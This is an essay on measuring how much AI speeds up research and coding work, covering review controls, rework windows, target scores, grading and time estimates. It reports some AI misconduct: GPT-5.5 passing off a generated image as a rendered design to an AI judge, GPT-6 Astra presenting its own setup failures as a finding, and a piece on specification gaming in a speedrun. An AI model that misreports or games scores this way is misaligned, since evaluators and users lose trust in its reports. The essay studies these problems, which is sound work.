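Known-good changes can't reveal a reviewer who accepts everything, so the queue also needs some with planted faults. Let *a* be the share of submissions that are really acceptable, *p* the chance that a reviewer accepts good work and *f* the chance that he accepts bad work. Then

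share accepted = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

METR's adjustment implicitly assumes that reviewers never accept a bad change (*f* = 0). On that assumption, if reviewers accept 68% of good changes (*p* = 0.68) and 34% of the changes being tested, then 50% of the tested changes are good (*a* = 0.50). If reviewers also accept one bad change in ten, *a* is only 41%. METR didn't include changes known to be bad as controls, so its study can't be used to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

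Researchers can also use controls to measure prejudice directly. They could take a human-written change known to be good and have an AI rewrite its comments and description without changing what the code does. Half the reviewers would see the original and half the rewrite. Any difference in acceptance beyond chance must come from the style. This would be worth doing even in a blinded study, because blinding hides the label but not the style.

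### Whose minutes count

Review takes the reviewer's time as well as the participant's, but most studies record only the participant's. Becker and colleagues, for instance, counted the time their developers spent on revisions but not the time others spent reading the code.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and the reviewer needs 15 minutes to check it. With AI, a careful participant spends 60 minutes, including reading through the draft, and the reviewer again needs 15. A less careful participant submits the AI's draft almost unread and lets the reviewer find the bugs. This takes the participant 40 minutes, including revisions, and the reviewer 45.

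| | Without AI | With AI, careful | With AI, barely read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 100 min | 60 min | 40 min |
| Reviewer | 15 min | 15 min | 45 min |
| Total | 115 min | 75 min | 85 min |
| Speedup on the participant's minutes | | 1.67x | 2.5x |
| Speedup on everyone's minutes | | 1.53x | 1.35x |

The careless approach looks much faster if you count only the participant's time, but it takes more time in total when you count everyone's. All three changes end up at the same quality, so no test or rubric applied to the finished work would show the difference.

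The reviewer is often more senior than the participant. If her minutes are worth twice the participant's, the careless approach has a speedup of exactly 1x. It also doesn't scale. One reviewer can keep up with six participants working without AI, but not with even one who submits drafts they have barely read, because each draft takes her 45 minutes to review and a new one arrives every 40.

It is hard to say how often this happens because there are few measurements of reviewing time. METR had its maintainers log the reviewing time for every change but did not report the figures. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for research on when AI-generated changes come with evidence a reviewer can verify, and when they leave the reviewer to deal with the uncertainty.

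The main result of an uplift study should therefore use the participant's and reviewer's combined working minutes, with the participant's own time reported beside it. The total measures what most people care about, which is how much human work the task takes. The reviewer's minutes should include reading the change, running it, writing comments and checking revisions, but not work that exists only because of the study, such as guessing the arm or judging control changes. A company that wants to know only how much faster its junior researchers work can use the participant's time alone, as long as the reviewers' time per task was about the same in both arms.

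AI reviewers use almost no human time, and by late 2026 many teams have one read every pull request first. But if an AI reviewer sends detailed comments to a participant in the arm without AI, that participant is getting AI help. To avoid this, the study can let only people in the AI arm use an AI reviewer before they submit, as one more tool, and have the same human reviewers make the final decision in both arms.

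## Rework after the clock stops

Work that passes its tests and review can still be unfinished. Suppose the team merges the restart fix, and three weeks later a machine fails and the training program can't resume. Somebody spends an hour finding out why and another 20 minutes repairing the code. Those 80 minutes are rework, meaning time spent repairing or improving an output after someone first declared it finished. If the fix needed them to meet the agreed standard, they count toward its completion time. A study that stops timing at the merge leaves them out, and if AI-assisted work needs more rework than other work, AI will look faster than it is.

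Later changes to the same code aren't always rework. If the team buys different machines, adapting the restart code to them is a new task, because the original engineer left nothing undone.

### When rework appears

Some rework comes straight after review, when the author still remembers the code and can deal with the comments in one sitting. Other rework comes after the merge, when people start using the code and find faults, and the person who fixes them may not be the one who wrote it. The hardest rework to see is the extra time the next developer spends understanding confusing code, such as 20 minutes on one function, because people don't report that time as they do bugs.

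When review weakens, more faults remain after the merge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed changes with traceable AI use less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines on the AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level. Comments on the other changes fell almost as far, to 46%. A study that stops at the merge may therefore miss more faults today than it would have two years ago.

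The follow-up window is the period during which a study keeps counting rework. If T is the time to the first submission and R(w) is the rework during window w, then

speedup = [T₀ + R₀(w)] / [T₁ + R₁(w)]

Suppose the restart fix takes 80 minutes to submit without AI and 40 with it. Without AI, the engineer then spends 25 minutes on review comments, and her team spends five minutes on a small repair in the first month and ten more over the next five months. The version made with AI needs 30 minutes after review, 20 in the first month to make it work on eight machines, and 30 later to untangle two copies of the same saving code.

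| Follow-up window | Total without AI | Total with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stop at submission) | 80 min | 40 min | 2.0x |
| Until the merge | 105 min | 70 min | 1.5x |
| Until 30 days after the merge | 110 min | 90 min | 1.2x |
| Until six months after the merge | 120 min | 120 min | 1.0x |

A longer window can also raise the speedup. If the version made with AI had come with better tests and needed no repairs after the merge, the six-month speedup would be 120/70, or 1.7x.

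Short windows miss faults that show up late, such as the restart shortcut that wastes hours only once a training run is weeks old. Longer windows catch more of these faults but also include rework caused by changes of plan and other people's mistakes, which makes it harder to tell which repairs belong to the original task.

Even a very long window only records the repairs that people make. If an evaluation script reports a meaningless score and nobody notices, its recorded rework is zero, although the work never met the standard. A plotting script that someone runs once and deletes will also have zero recorded rework, but that zero is probably correct.

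### Between submission and merge

METR's 2025 trial is the closest evidence to the original task, because developers reported their time before and after review separately. Becker and colleagues found that, after review, tasks took another 15 minutes on average when developers used AI and nine when they didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the somewhat longer tasks in the AI arm may explain part of it. If real, the extra six minutes would be about 5% of a typical two-hour task.

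Reviewers had not reached 27 of the tasks when the study ended, so nobody knew how much more work those tasks needed. Becker and colleagues filled the gaps with the average for the same arm. They also tested two extreme assumptions, adding an hour to every unreviewed task in one arm and nothing in the other, then the reverse, and got slowdowns of 14% and 23%. The 19% slowdown therefore doesn't depend much on the missing reviews. The trial has no data on repairs after the merge.

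Larger datasets give conflicting evidence on whether AI-written code needs more revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in rounds at one software company after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change. But changes the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Much of that extra time may have been waiting, since the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled. These figures can't be converted into minutes of rework, because a round of revision can take two minutes or two hours.

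### When another developer takes over

A reviewer can accept code that the next developer will struggle to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in a two-phase experiment. Its results cover 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, who worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, 39 people added a feature with AI and 37 added the same feature without it. In the second, 75 new people each took over one of the finished versions and added another feature without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 40 of them to code from the AI group and 35 to code from the other group.

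Among the first developers, the median completion time was 30.7% lower for those who used AI than for those who didn't, a speedup of 1.44x. Borg and colleagues didn't randomize this comparison. They gave AI to people who already used and liked it, hoping that everyone would then follow the rules. The AI users may have been faster for other reasons, although slightly more of them were beginners in Java.

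The second developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the code written without AI. The 95% confidence interval for this 37-minute difference runs from 90 minutes quicker to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code (p = 0.56).

The second phase was too small to show that the two kinds of code were equally good. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They had 75, which lowered the chance to about 57%, and to 17% for a small difference. Suppose the first feature takes three hours without AI, so a 30.7% saving is 55 minutes. If the next developer took 38 minutes longer because of the AI-assisted code, which the data can't rule out, that would cancel more than two thirds of the saving. If two developers each took 38 minutes longer, that would cancel all of it.

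A Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an explicit starting assumption, gave a 76% probability that code that habitual AI users wrote with AI was quicker to extend. Starting from a pessimistic assumption about AI lowered the probability to below 40%. With stronger data, the result would have depended less on the starting assumption.

The quality bar is also a problem. Every solution had to pass acceptance tests, but Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions otherwise vague so that people would apply their own standards. Twenty-one participants said they didn't know when their work was good enough. One of the second developers spent about 13 hours on the task, much of it improving the existing code. Another said the code changes themselves probably took less than five minutes.

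Random assignment spreads these habits evenly across the two groups on average, although they add a lot of noise. But the code that people take over may influence how much they tidy up. Of those who started from AI-assisted code, 55% made a complicated method more complicated, compared with 31% of the others. Adding a condition to a long method is usually quicker than restructuring it, so part of the shorter median time could come from stopping at a lower standard. Other measures don't support this explanation. People with AI-assisted code also removed complicated methods more often, and the finished code in the two groups got nearly the same average score from an automatic quality checker (8.49 and 8.44 out of 10).

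The times are rough. Almost half of all participants didn't finish in one sitting, and for most of these the researchers relied on participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so if bad code made some people give up, the times don't reflect it. The experiment is still useful evidence against a very large penalty, since 38 extra minutes is 22% of the 173-minute median. It dates from late 2024, when most of the AI users had code completion or a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about code from current agents.

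### What a flat revert rate misses

The data from the company that He and colleagues studied cover a longer period, from January 2024 to April 2026, and include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly over the period.

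This is reassuring, but reverts are a small part of rework. A team that finds a bug will often patch it instead of undoing the whole change, and nobody reverts code just because it is hard to read. He and colleagues point out that reverts and other short-term signals miss undiscovered defects, incidents and poor maintainability. The share can also fall while the work of reverting grows. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 80% more pull requests and 40% more reverts than before, which cuts the share by about a fifth.

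Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their previous level, faster than any other category the researchers tracked. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, so they checked what developers did after merging a change. Within seven days of merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, and 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The result was similar after 14 days. Bad code shouldn't make people add features, so the most likely explanation is that these developers were busier.

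The test is clever but coarse, because it links any two pull requests with the same author and repository, even if they touch unrelated files, and misses repairs by anyone else. People also reviewed the code less closely. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers did more of the work, so some faults that a person would once have caught may still be in the code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right, but say they can't rule out problems that develop more slowly.

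### Warnings, complexity and hours

Studies of whole repositories are more worrying. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and stayed up. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 41%. A further analysis suggested that the extra warnings and complexity later slowed the projects down.

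In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that, among projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent, complexity rose by 53% in those that kept no instructions or settings for the AI in their repository and by 27% in those that did. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much in the projects without instructions or settings. An earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues, which the paper summarizes, found about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity after projects adopted agents.

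Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, measured rework directly, but only rework done before the code was merged. They studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the first preview of GitHub Copilot in 2021, comparing those in languages Copilot officially supported with those in other languages. Contributors revised their pull requests 2.4% more in the supported languages. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

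Nobody knows how to convert these percentages into time spent on rework. One warning may point to an unused variable that takes ten seconds to delete, another to a fault that takes two days to track down, and a team may ignore both for years. Xu and colleagues' measure is closer to time, and the increase there looks tiny. If an author normally spends 25 minutes on revisions, 2.4% more is 36 seconds. The experienced developers' lost commits could matter much more, but commits also vary in how much work they represent.

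These studies also compare projects, while a speedup is measured on the same task. A team that ships twice as many features will have more to repair even if each feature is as good as before. More code also usually brings more warnings and greater total complexity, although the Cursor study found that complexity rose even after adjusting for the pace of development.

The projects also chose when to adopt AI. A team might install Cursor because it is about to add many new features, which would make the code more complicated anyway. The researchers matched projects on their activity over the previous six months, but they couldn't match them on their plans. In the study of agents, teams that write instructions for the AI may be more careful in general, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge.

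Statistical adjustment is only a partial remedy. In the company with the doubling target, the estimated increase in a developer's pull requests after adopting AI is 14% with one standard method and 42% with another. Data that leave this much doubt about the main effect can't settle a subtler question about repairs. A better study would randomly assign AI to tasks, as METR did, and then track the code after the tasks are finished.

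### Counting rework in practice

The simplest way to measure rework is to fix the windows before the study starts, say at 30 and 90 days after each task's merge, and ask whoever repairs the code to log their minutes. If the researchers instead stop counting on a single date, problems will have had longer to appear in tasks that finished early, and if AI is fast, many of those tasks will be AI-assisted. The study therefore has to continue for 90 days after the last merge. Otherwise some of the rework times will be censored, meaning the researchers know only that they are at least as long as recorded.

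Faults appear only if people use the code, so it also helps to schedule some use. For the restart fix, the researchers could interrupt a real training run once a week on varying numbers of machines, which would give every version the same chance to fail.

A second developer's timed task can pick up confusing code that never causes a bug. Borg and colleagues' design would be stronger if the researchers also randomized the use of AI in the first phase and wrote a checklist for both tasks. Each second developer could extend several pieces of code, half of them AI-assisted, without knowing which were which. Let S₀ and S₁ be the times needed to extend the versions made without and with AI, and *k* the number of similar extensions the code is likely to get. Then

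speedup = T₀ / [T₁ + *k* × (S₁ − S₀)]

Suppose the original task takes 100 minutes without AI and 60 with it, and an extension takes 50 minutes on the version written without AI and 58 on the version written with it. Only the eight-minute difference counts as rework, so the speedup is 100/68, or 1.47x, with one extension and 100/100, or 1x, with five. Adding the whole extension to both sides would give 150/118, or 1.27x, for one extension, but that counts 50 minutes of new work that even good code would have needed. The researchers have to guess *k*, the number of extensions, which is zero for a throwaway script.

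Researchers can trace fixes back to their source on real projects without setting any extra tasks. Version control records which change last touched each line. When someone fixes a bug, the researchers can look up the lines the fix replaced, find the study task that produced them and add the minutes spent on the fix to that task's time. This is more precise than matching fixes to tasks by author and repository.

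Tracing a repair to its original task through the lines it replaces works badly when the fault was something missing. Making the restart code work on eight machines might mean adding a new file, which replaces no earlier lines and so can't be traced. Reformatting a file also makes old lines look new. Developers should therefore name the original task whenever they log a repair, and someone who doesn't know which arm the task came from should decide whether the later work was a repair or a new request.

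AI can also speed up the repairs, and all of these methods have to account for that. Suppose a task takes 80 minutes to submit without AI and 40 with it, and both versions then need repairs that take 40 minutes by hand or 20 with AI.

| Who may use AI for repairs | Total without AI at first | Total with AI at first | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the arm that had it at first | 120 min | 60 min | 2.0x |
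| Everyone | 100 min | 60 min | 1.7x |
| Nobody | 120 min | 80 min | 1.5x |

An uplift study should normally use the first rule, because it compares working with AI throughout to working without it throughout. If everyone repairs with AI, the arm without AI gets some of AI's benefit. Banning AI from all repairs, as Borg and colleagues did for their second developers, is a good way to test the code itself, but few teams now repair code without AI.

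Because researchers can hardly stop a team from using AI for 90 days, they can collect the faults found in that time and return each one to the original participant in a timed session, with AI allowed or banned as it was for the original task. The AI arm should use the same model as before, because a newer one could make the repairs faster even if the original work was no better.

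## Timing work against a score or a grade

Much research never reaches a merge. An engineer speeding up a training script can always try one more idea, and an analysis is finished when somebody decides to rely on it. Researchers can still compare speed fairly here if they measure the quality of each output and compare how long people took to reach the same quality.

### Reaching a target score

The simplest case is a task with a numerical score, such as the time a script takes to run. Everyone works on the same task, and the researchers log each participant's best valid score as the session goes on. They then choose a target score *s* and look up when each group reached it. If t₀(s) is the time the first group took and t₁(s) the time the second group took, then

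speedup at s = t₀(s) / t₁(s)

Nobody has to declare the work finished, so a group can't look fast by stopping early. Extra documentation earns no points, so participants have little reason to write it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to reduce the runtime of the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further on new data). The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speedup of 8/4.4, or about 1.8x.

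Both groups had AI, so this is the speedup from a newer model over an older one. The pilot had no arm without AI, so it didn't measure how much faster either group was than an unaided engineer. If people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people without AI, people with Fable 5 would be 3.6x as fast as people without AI. But multiplying the two speedups is valid only if both are for the same task and the same target score. Somebody would have to measure how long an unaided engineer takes to reach the score the Opus group reached in eight hours, which in this example would be 16 hours, twice the length of the session.

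There is still a good practical reason to compare two models. Participants' reluctance to work without AI hampered METR's second trial, and someone assigned an older model has less reason to object than someone assigned no AI.

The 1.8x speedup comes from one optimization job. More participants would make it more precise, but it would still be weak evidence about the next job, because tasks differ in how much AI helps. METR also reviews notes like this one less than its research posts. The speedup counts only active human time. If the rules let an agent keep testing ideas while its user is asleep, a task with eight hours of human time can include days of machine time, and the speedup then measures a saving in human attention.

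The method grew out of an older kind of test, such as RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024. RE-Bench consists of seven AI research tasks, one of which is also to speed up a fine-tuning script. Each task comes with a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips and a way to check the score. Human experts and AI agents worked on the tasks separately under the same conditions, whereas everyone in the 2026 pilot was a person working with an AI. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when given two hours per task, but the experts were slightly ahead when given eight. The agents reached low scores faster than the experts but high scores more slowly, so no single multiple describes the difference in speed.

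### Choosing the target

The speedup depends on the target, even when one group is ahead throughout. Suppose two groups spend eight hours making a script run faster, one with an older AI tool and the other with a newer one.

| Target (cut in the script's runtime) | Older tool | Newer tool | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 1.25x |
| 40% | 3 hours | 2 hours | 1.5x |
| 50% | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.0x |
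| 60% | Not reached | 7 hours | Undefined |
| 70% | Not reached | Not reached | Undefined |

At 60%, the older tool's time is censored, meaning that timing stopped before its group reached the target. If the group would eventually have reached it, the speedup is at least 8/7, or about 1.1x, but that bound isn't very useful. If the group would never have reached it, no ratio of times exists, and the researchers should just say that only one group reached the target.

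Researchers should fix the target, or a rule for setting it, before they see the curves, because choosing it afterwards would let them choose the reported speedup. The pilot used the older model's level at the end of the session as its target. This rule is sensible because it needs no guess about what people can achieve and the older group reaches the target by definition, but it makes the target depend on luck. If the older group in the table had finished at 52%, the newer tool would have taken about 4.6 hours to match it, a speedup of 1.7x. If it had finished at 48%, the newer tool would have taken 3.6 hours, a speedup of 2.2x. A two-point change in the score has a large effect on the speedup because progress is slow by then.

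An easy target can also hide what makes one tool better than another. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two models it tested improved on their baseline by about 23%, mostly by shortening an unnecessarily long training schedule. Both considered training on smaller images in the early stages, which is how Fable had beaten the record, but neither tried it. If the target had been a 20% improvement, shortening the schedule would have been enough, and the most important idea would not have affected the result.

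Researchers also have to decide whose time to use. Suppose four people work for eight hours, and one of them finds a trick that cuts the runtime by 80% while the other three manage 20% each. The average cut is 35%, which passes a 30% target that three of the four people never reached. A better method is to record when each person reaches the target, then report the median time and the share who reached it.

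Timing each participant individually also means that the units of the score don't matter. A participant reaches "runtime below 30 minutes" at the same moment whether the researchers plot minutes, percentages or logarithms, so the researchers don't have to decide whether going from 40% to 50% is worth as much as going from 50% to 60%. If they average the scores first, the units matter again, because the average of the logarithms can cross the target at a different time from the average of the minutes.

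METR (2026) proposes a related measure that uses money instead of time. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on an optimization problem is the budget at which the agent and a human would improve the score equally. If an agent makes more progress than a human for $500, the same progress for $1,000 and less for $2,000, its horizon is $1,000. Unlike the target-score method, which fixes the score, this measure compares scores at equal cost. It also compares an agent with a human, so it doesn't measure how much the agent speeds a human up.

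### Keeping the score honest

A score fixes quality only if it rewards the right thing. If the score is the runtime of a fine-tuning script, for example, the easiest way to halve it is to skip half the training. A study therefore needs validity rules as well as a score. For this task, the rules could require that the script train on the same data as the original, that the finished model do as well as the original on a hidden test, within an agreed tolerance, and that the script not load results saved from an earlier run. A judge should check these rules on a clean machine.

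The judge will sometimes reject a solution hours after the participant found it, so the researchers should save a copy of every scored version. If a participant reached the target after two hours with a version that broke the rules and after five hours with one that followed them, the correct time is five hours. Without the copies, the researchers would know only that the two-hour figure was wrong.

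Scores are also noisy, and AI makes it easy to exploit the noise by accident. If repeated runs of one unchanged script vary with a standard deviation of 2%, the fastest of ten runs will look about 3% faster than the average run, and the fastest of 100 will look about 5% faster. A participant whose agent tries 100 useless variations will therefore seem to beat one whose agent tries ten. Rerunning the chosen version several times and scoring only the new runs removes this advantage.

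### Grading reports and analyses

An experiment report or a data analysis has no runtime to measure, so somebody has to read and judge it. The precautions for code review, such as rubrics and blinding, apply here too. A further difficulty is that graders usually score the work after timing has ended, so the researchers know the time and grade for each output but not how long work of equal quality would take.

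Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, measured both time and grades in an experiment. They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the writing without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, a speedup of 1.67x, and raised the average grade by 18%. Since the faster group also did better work, the speedup at fixed quality was probably above 1.67x. Nobody measured how long people without ChatGPT would have needed to earn the higher grade, so we don't know how far above.

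Researchers can measure how long AI-assisted work takes to match the quality of unassisted work by grading drafts as well as finished reports. Participants can save a copy every half hour for blind graders to score in random order. The researchers then find when the AI-assisted drafts first reached the target score, which is the final grade of the unassisted work. This method gives graders many more documents to read. Each grader should see only one draft of any given report, because some will otherwise notice paragraphs they have seen before.

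Graders can also compare outputs in pairs and pick the better one. Most people find this easier than deciding whether a report deserves a six or a seven, and it doesn't matter if one grader is stricter than another. But a comparison doesn't show whether either report is good enough to use. To set a minimum standard, researchers can include a report they agree in advance is just acceptable, and count an output as finished if graders prefer it to that one.

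The required quality can also be the standard an employer sets for its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models in November on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two models named in the title, which led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric of what Epoch would expect of a human employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have returned it for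 revision or rejected it on every task.

Epoch tested AI working alone and didn't time any people, so its results don't include a speedup, but they show why a partial grade is hard to turn into time. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, since the models may have met the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI, and someone using AI gets a draft to 65% in one hour. The speedup is 5x if the rest takes one more hour, but 1.1x if it takes eight more.

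Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. That is reasonable for a test of what AI can't yet do. An uplift study that dropped such tasks would leave out the work where AI saves the most time, so it would underestimate the speedup.

For some research, graders may put everything in the bottom category. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of AI on work relevant to AI research, some of it hard to score. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Such a score can't distinguish a design that needs an hour's work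 from one that needs a new idea.

### How far to trust the graders

Graders who read the same work often disagree. Suppose each grader sees two outputs, one of which really is better, and picks it with probability *r*, independently of the other graders. Then two graders agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an anonymous set of notes on grading complex work, reports that human experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Under a simple model, this means each expert picks the better output about 82% of the time, and a majority vote of three experts is right about 92% of the time. The notes report 66% agreement between an AI grader and the experts, and describe the five-point gap as narrow. But under the same model, the AI picks the better output only about 75% of the time, so it is wrong in one comparison out of four, while an expert is wrong in one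 out of every five or six.

These mistakes don't favour either arm, but they make the arms look more alike than they are. If the unaided output is really better in 70% of pairs, experts who are right 82% of the time will prefer it in about 63%, and the AI grader will prefer it in 60%. With a few dozen pairs, the researchers could easily attribute that preference to chance and announce a speedup at equal quality. A finding of no difference is reassuring only if the graders would have noticed one. Researchers can test this by planting faults, as in code review, for instance by removing a necessary check from one report in a pair.

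AI graders are tempting because they can read every draft in a study, and they sometimes grade well. RAND, a research institute, tested AI grading on several datasets, including one on biology techniques. A single rubric reduced the AI's errors more than elaborate multi-stage systems did, and in several cases the AI was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. But matching non-experts is a low standard for judging research, because they miss a lot.

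The bigger danger is that an AI grader's accuracy changes with the work it grades. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens a piece of work in the software a client would use and decides whether the client would accept it. The center tuned the judge's pass mark on four older AI systems so that it passed 3.3% of their work, the same share as human judges had. When the judge graded two newer models, it passed far too much of their work. One of them, GPT-5.5, had submitted a good-looking picture of a 3D design that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering it from the design.

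A pass mark that is right for weak work can be much too low for work that looks professional. In an uplift study, the AI arm's reports are likely to be more polished, so an AI grader that is too lenient on polished work would give that arm more false passes and inflate the measured speedup. Researchers who use an AI grader should have people grade a random sample from each arm and compare the grader's error rates between arms, because an overall accuracy figure would hide the difference.

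The choice of grading model also matters. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* notes that a grader based on GPT-5 agreed less with human experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* describes an experiment by the economist Grundl in which AI reviewers ranked analyses of the same data in groups of four, three by AI agents and one by a human team. The reviewers read the code as well as the reports and followed a detailed template, which is better than most grading. But a high ranking for the AI analyses could reflect either better analysis or the reviewers' preference for the way AI writes, so a panel of human economists would have to confirm it.

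### Errors that only a rerun reveals

Careful graders can also miss errors that the report doesn't show. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, the chunks of text that a model produces. As a result, 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues caught the mistake, but a grader who had only the write-up would have seen what looked like a clear, specific and interesting result.

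Someone has to rerun the experiment with a bigger budget to be sure. If the failures disappear, they came from the setup. Reading the logs may be enough for a fault this simple, but a replicator who starts from the question and the raw data, without looking at the original code, can also find faults the author never recorded.

Replication can also wrongly fail sound work. In Grundl's experiment, every team used the same data to estimate how eligibility for DACA, a US immigration programme, affected full-time work. In the first of three tasks, teams could choose almost everything about the study's design. In the last, they had cleaned data and strict instructions. When analysts have as much freedom as in the first task, a replicator can get a different number without either person making a mistake. For a timing study, the replicator should follow the original's stated choices and check whether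 they produce the stated result, and a second person should judge whether those choices were reasonable.

Rerunning every output is too much work, but a study can rerun a random sample from each arm and count the hidden errors. If reruns overturn three of ten reports written with AI and one of ten written without, that is a warning, although a difference this small could easily be chance. The researchers should return the failed reports to their writers and restart the clock, as they would with code that failed review. They should draw the sample only after everyone has submitted, so that nobody knows beforehand which reports will be rerun.

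### Estimating the time to do it by hand

The third approach starts from finished work. Researchers take something a person made with AI and estimate how long an expert without AI would need to make the same thing. In the notation used earlier, where q₁ is the quality at which people with AI stop, the speedup is

estimated T₀(q₁) / T₁(q₁)

The numerator and denominator refer to the same output, so a difference in quality between arms can't bias the ratio. The study also doesn't need an arm without AI, which matters now that people avoid such arms. However, the time in the numerator is an estimate.

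Epoch AI used this approach on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It collected 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 and had three AI models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimate how long each pull request would take one experienced engineer who knew the code and had no AI tools. It gave the models the title, the description, the commit messages and a sample of the changed code. It told them to count design, testing and debugging but not waiting or review, and to treat the number of lines as a weak signal, since a 500-line renaming can be quick and 60 subtle lines can take a day.

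Epoch took the middle of the three estimates for each change. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked on the code, dividing a change's hours evenly across days if its commits fell on several.

| Quarter | Working days | Share with at least 24 estimated hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
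| October to December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

The first and last quarters are incomplete. The 2.0% at the start represents just two days, so the rise from under 1% in late summer 2025 to 8.2% is better evidence of a trend. Nobody could complete 24 hours' worth of unaided work in a day by hand. If the engineer completed that much in an eight-hour day, the speedup would be 3x.

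Epoch inferred when work was done from commit dates and didn't record how long anyone worked. If an engineer spends a week on a change and commits everything on Friday, the whole week's work counts as Friday's. Some of the impossible days may therefore contain an ordinary week's work. This wouldn't explain the rise unless engineers had also started waiting longer to commit their work.

The estimates are rough as well. The three judges agreed closely on which changes were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate were too high by that factor, a day estimated to contain 24 hours of work would contain 9.6, which a person can do without AI. Epoch repeated 20 estimates with more reasoning time, and the median estimate changed by about 10%. Giving the judges the whole change to read and tools for exploring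 the files made almost no further difference. The judges are therefore consistent, but they could all be making the same error.

The method comes from Amy Deng at METR, who applied it to full records of people working with agents. In that study, the AI's estimates were within a factor of two to three of human estimates. Epoch points out that this check doesn't carry over to its own data, because its judges saw less. The check also only compared the AI's estimates with human ones, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge time.

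### Work nobody would have done by hand

Even perfect time estimates would credit AI with work that people would not have done without it. Suppose an engineer spends 40 minutes with AI and produces the restart fix, which would take an hour by hand, and a page of charts showing every past restart, which would take three hours. Doing both by hand would take 240 minutes, so the speedup is 6x. But without AI, she would have made only the fix. If the team would have given up at most 20 minutes of work to have the charts, her output was worth 80 minutes (60 for the fix and 20 for the charts), and the gain is 2x.

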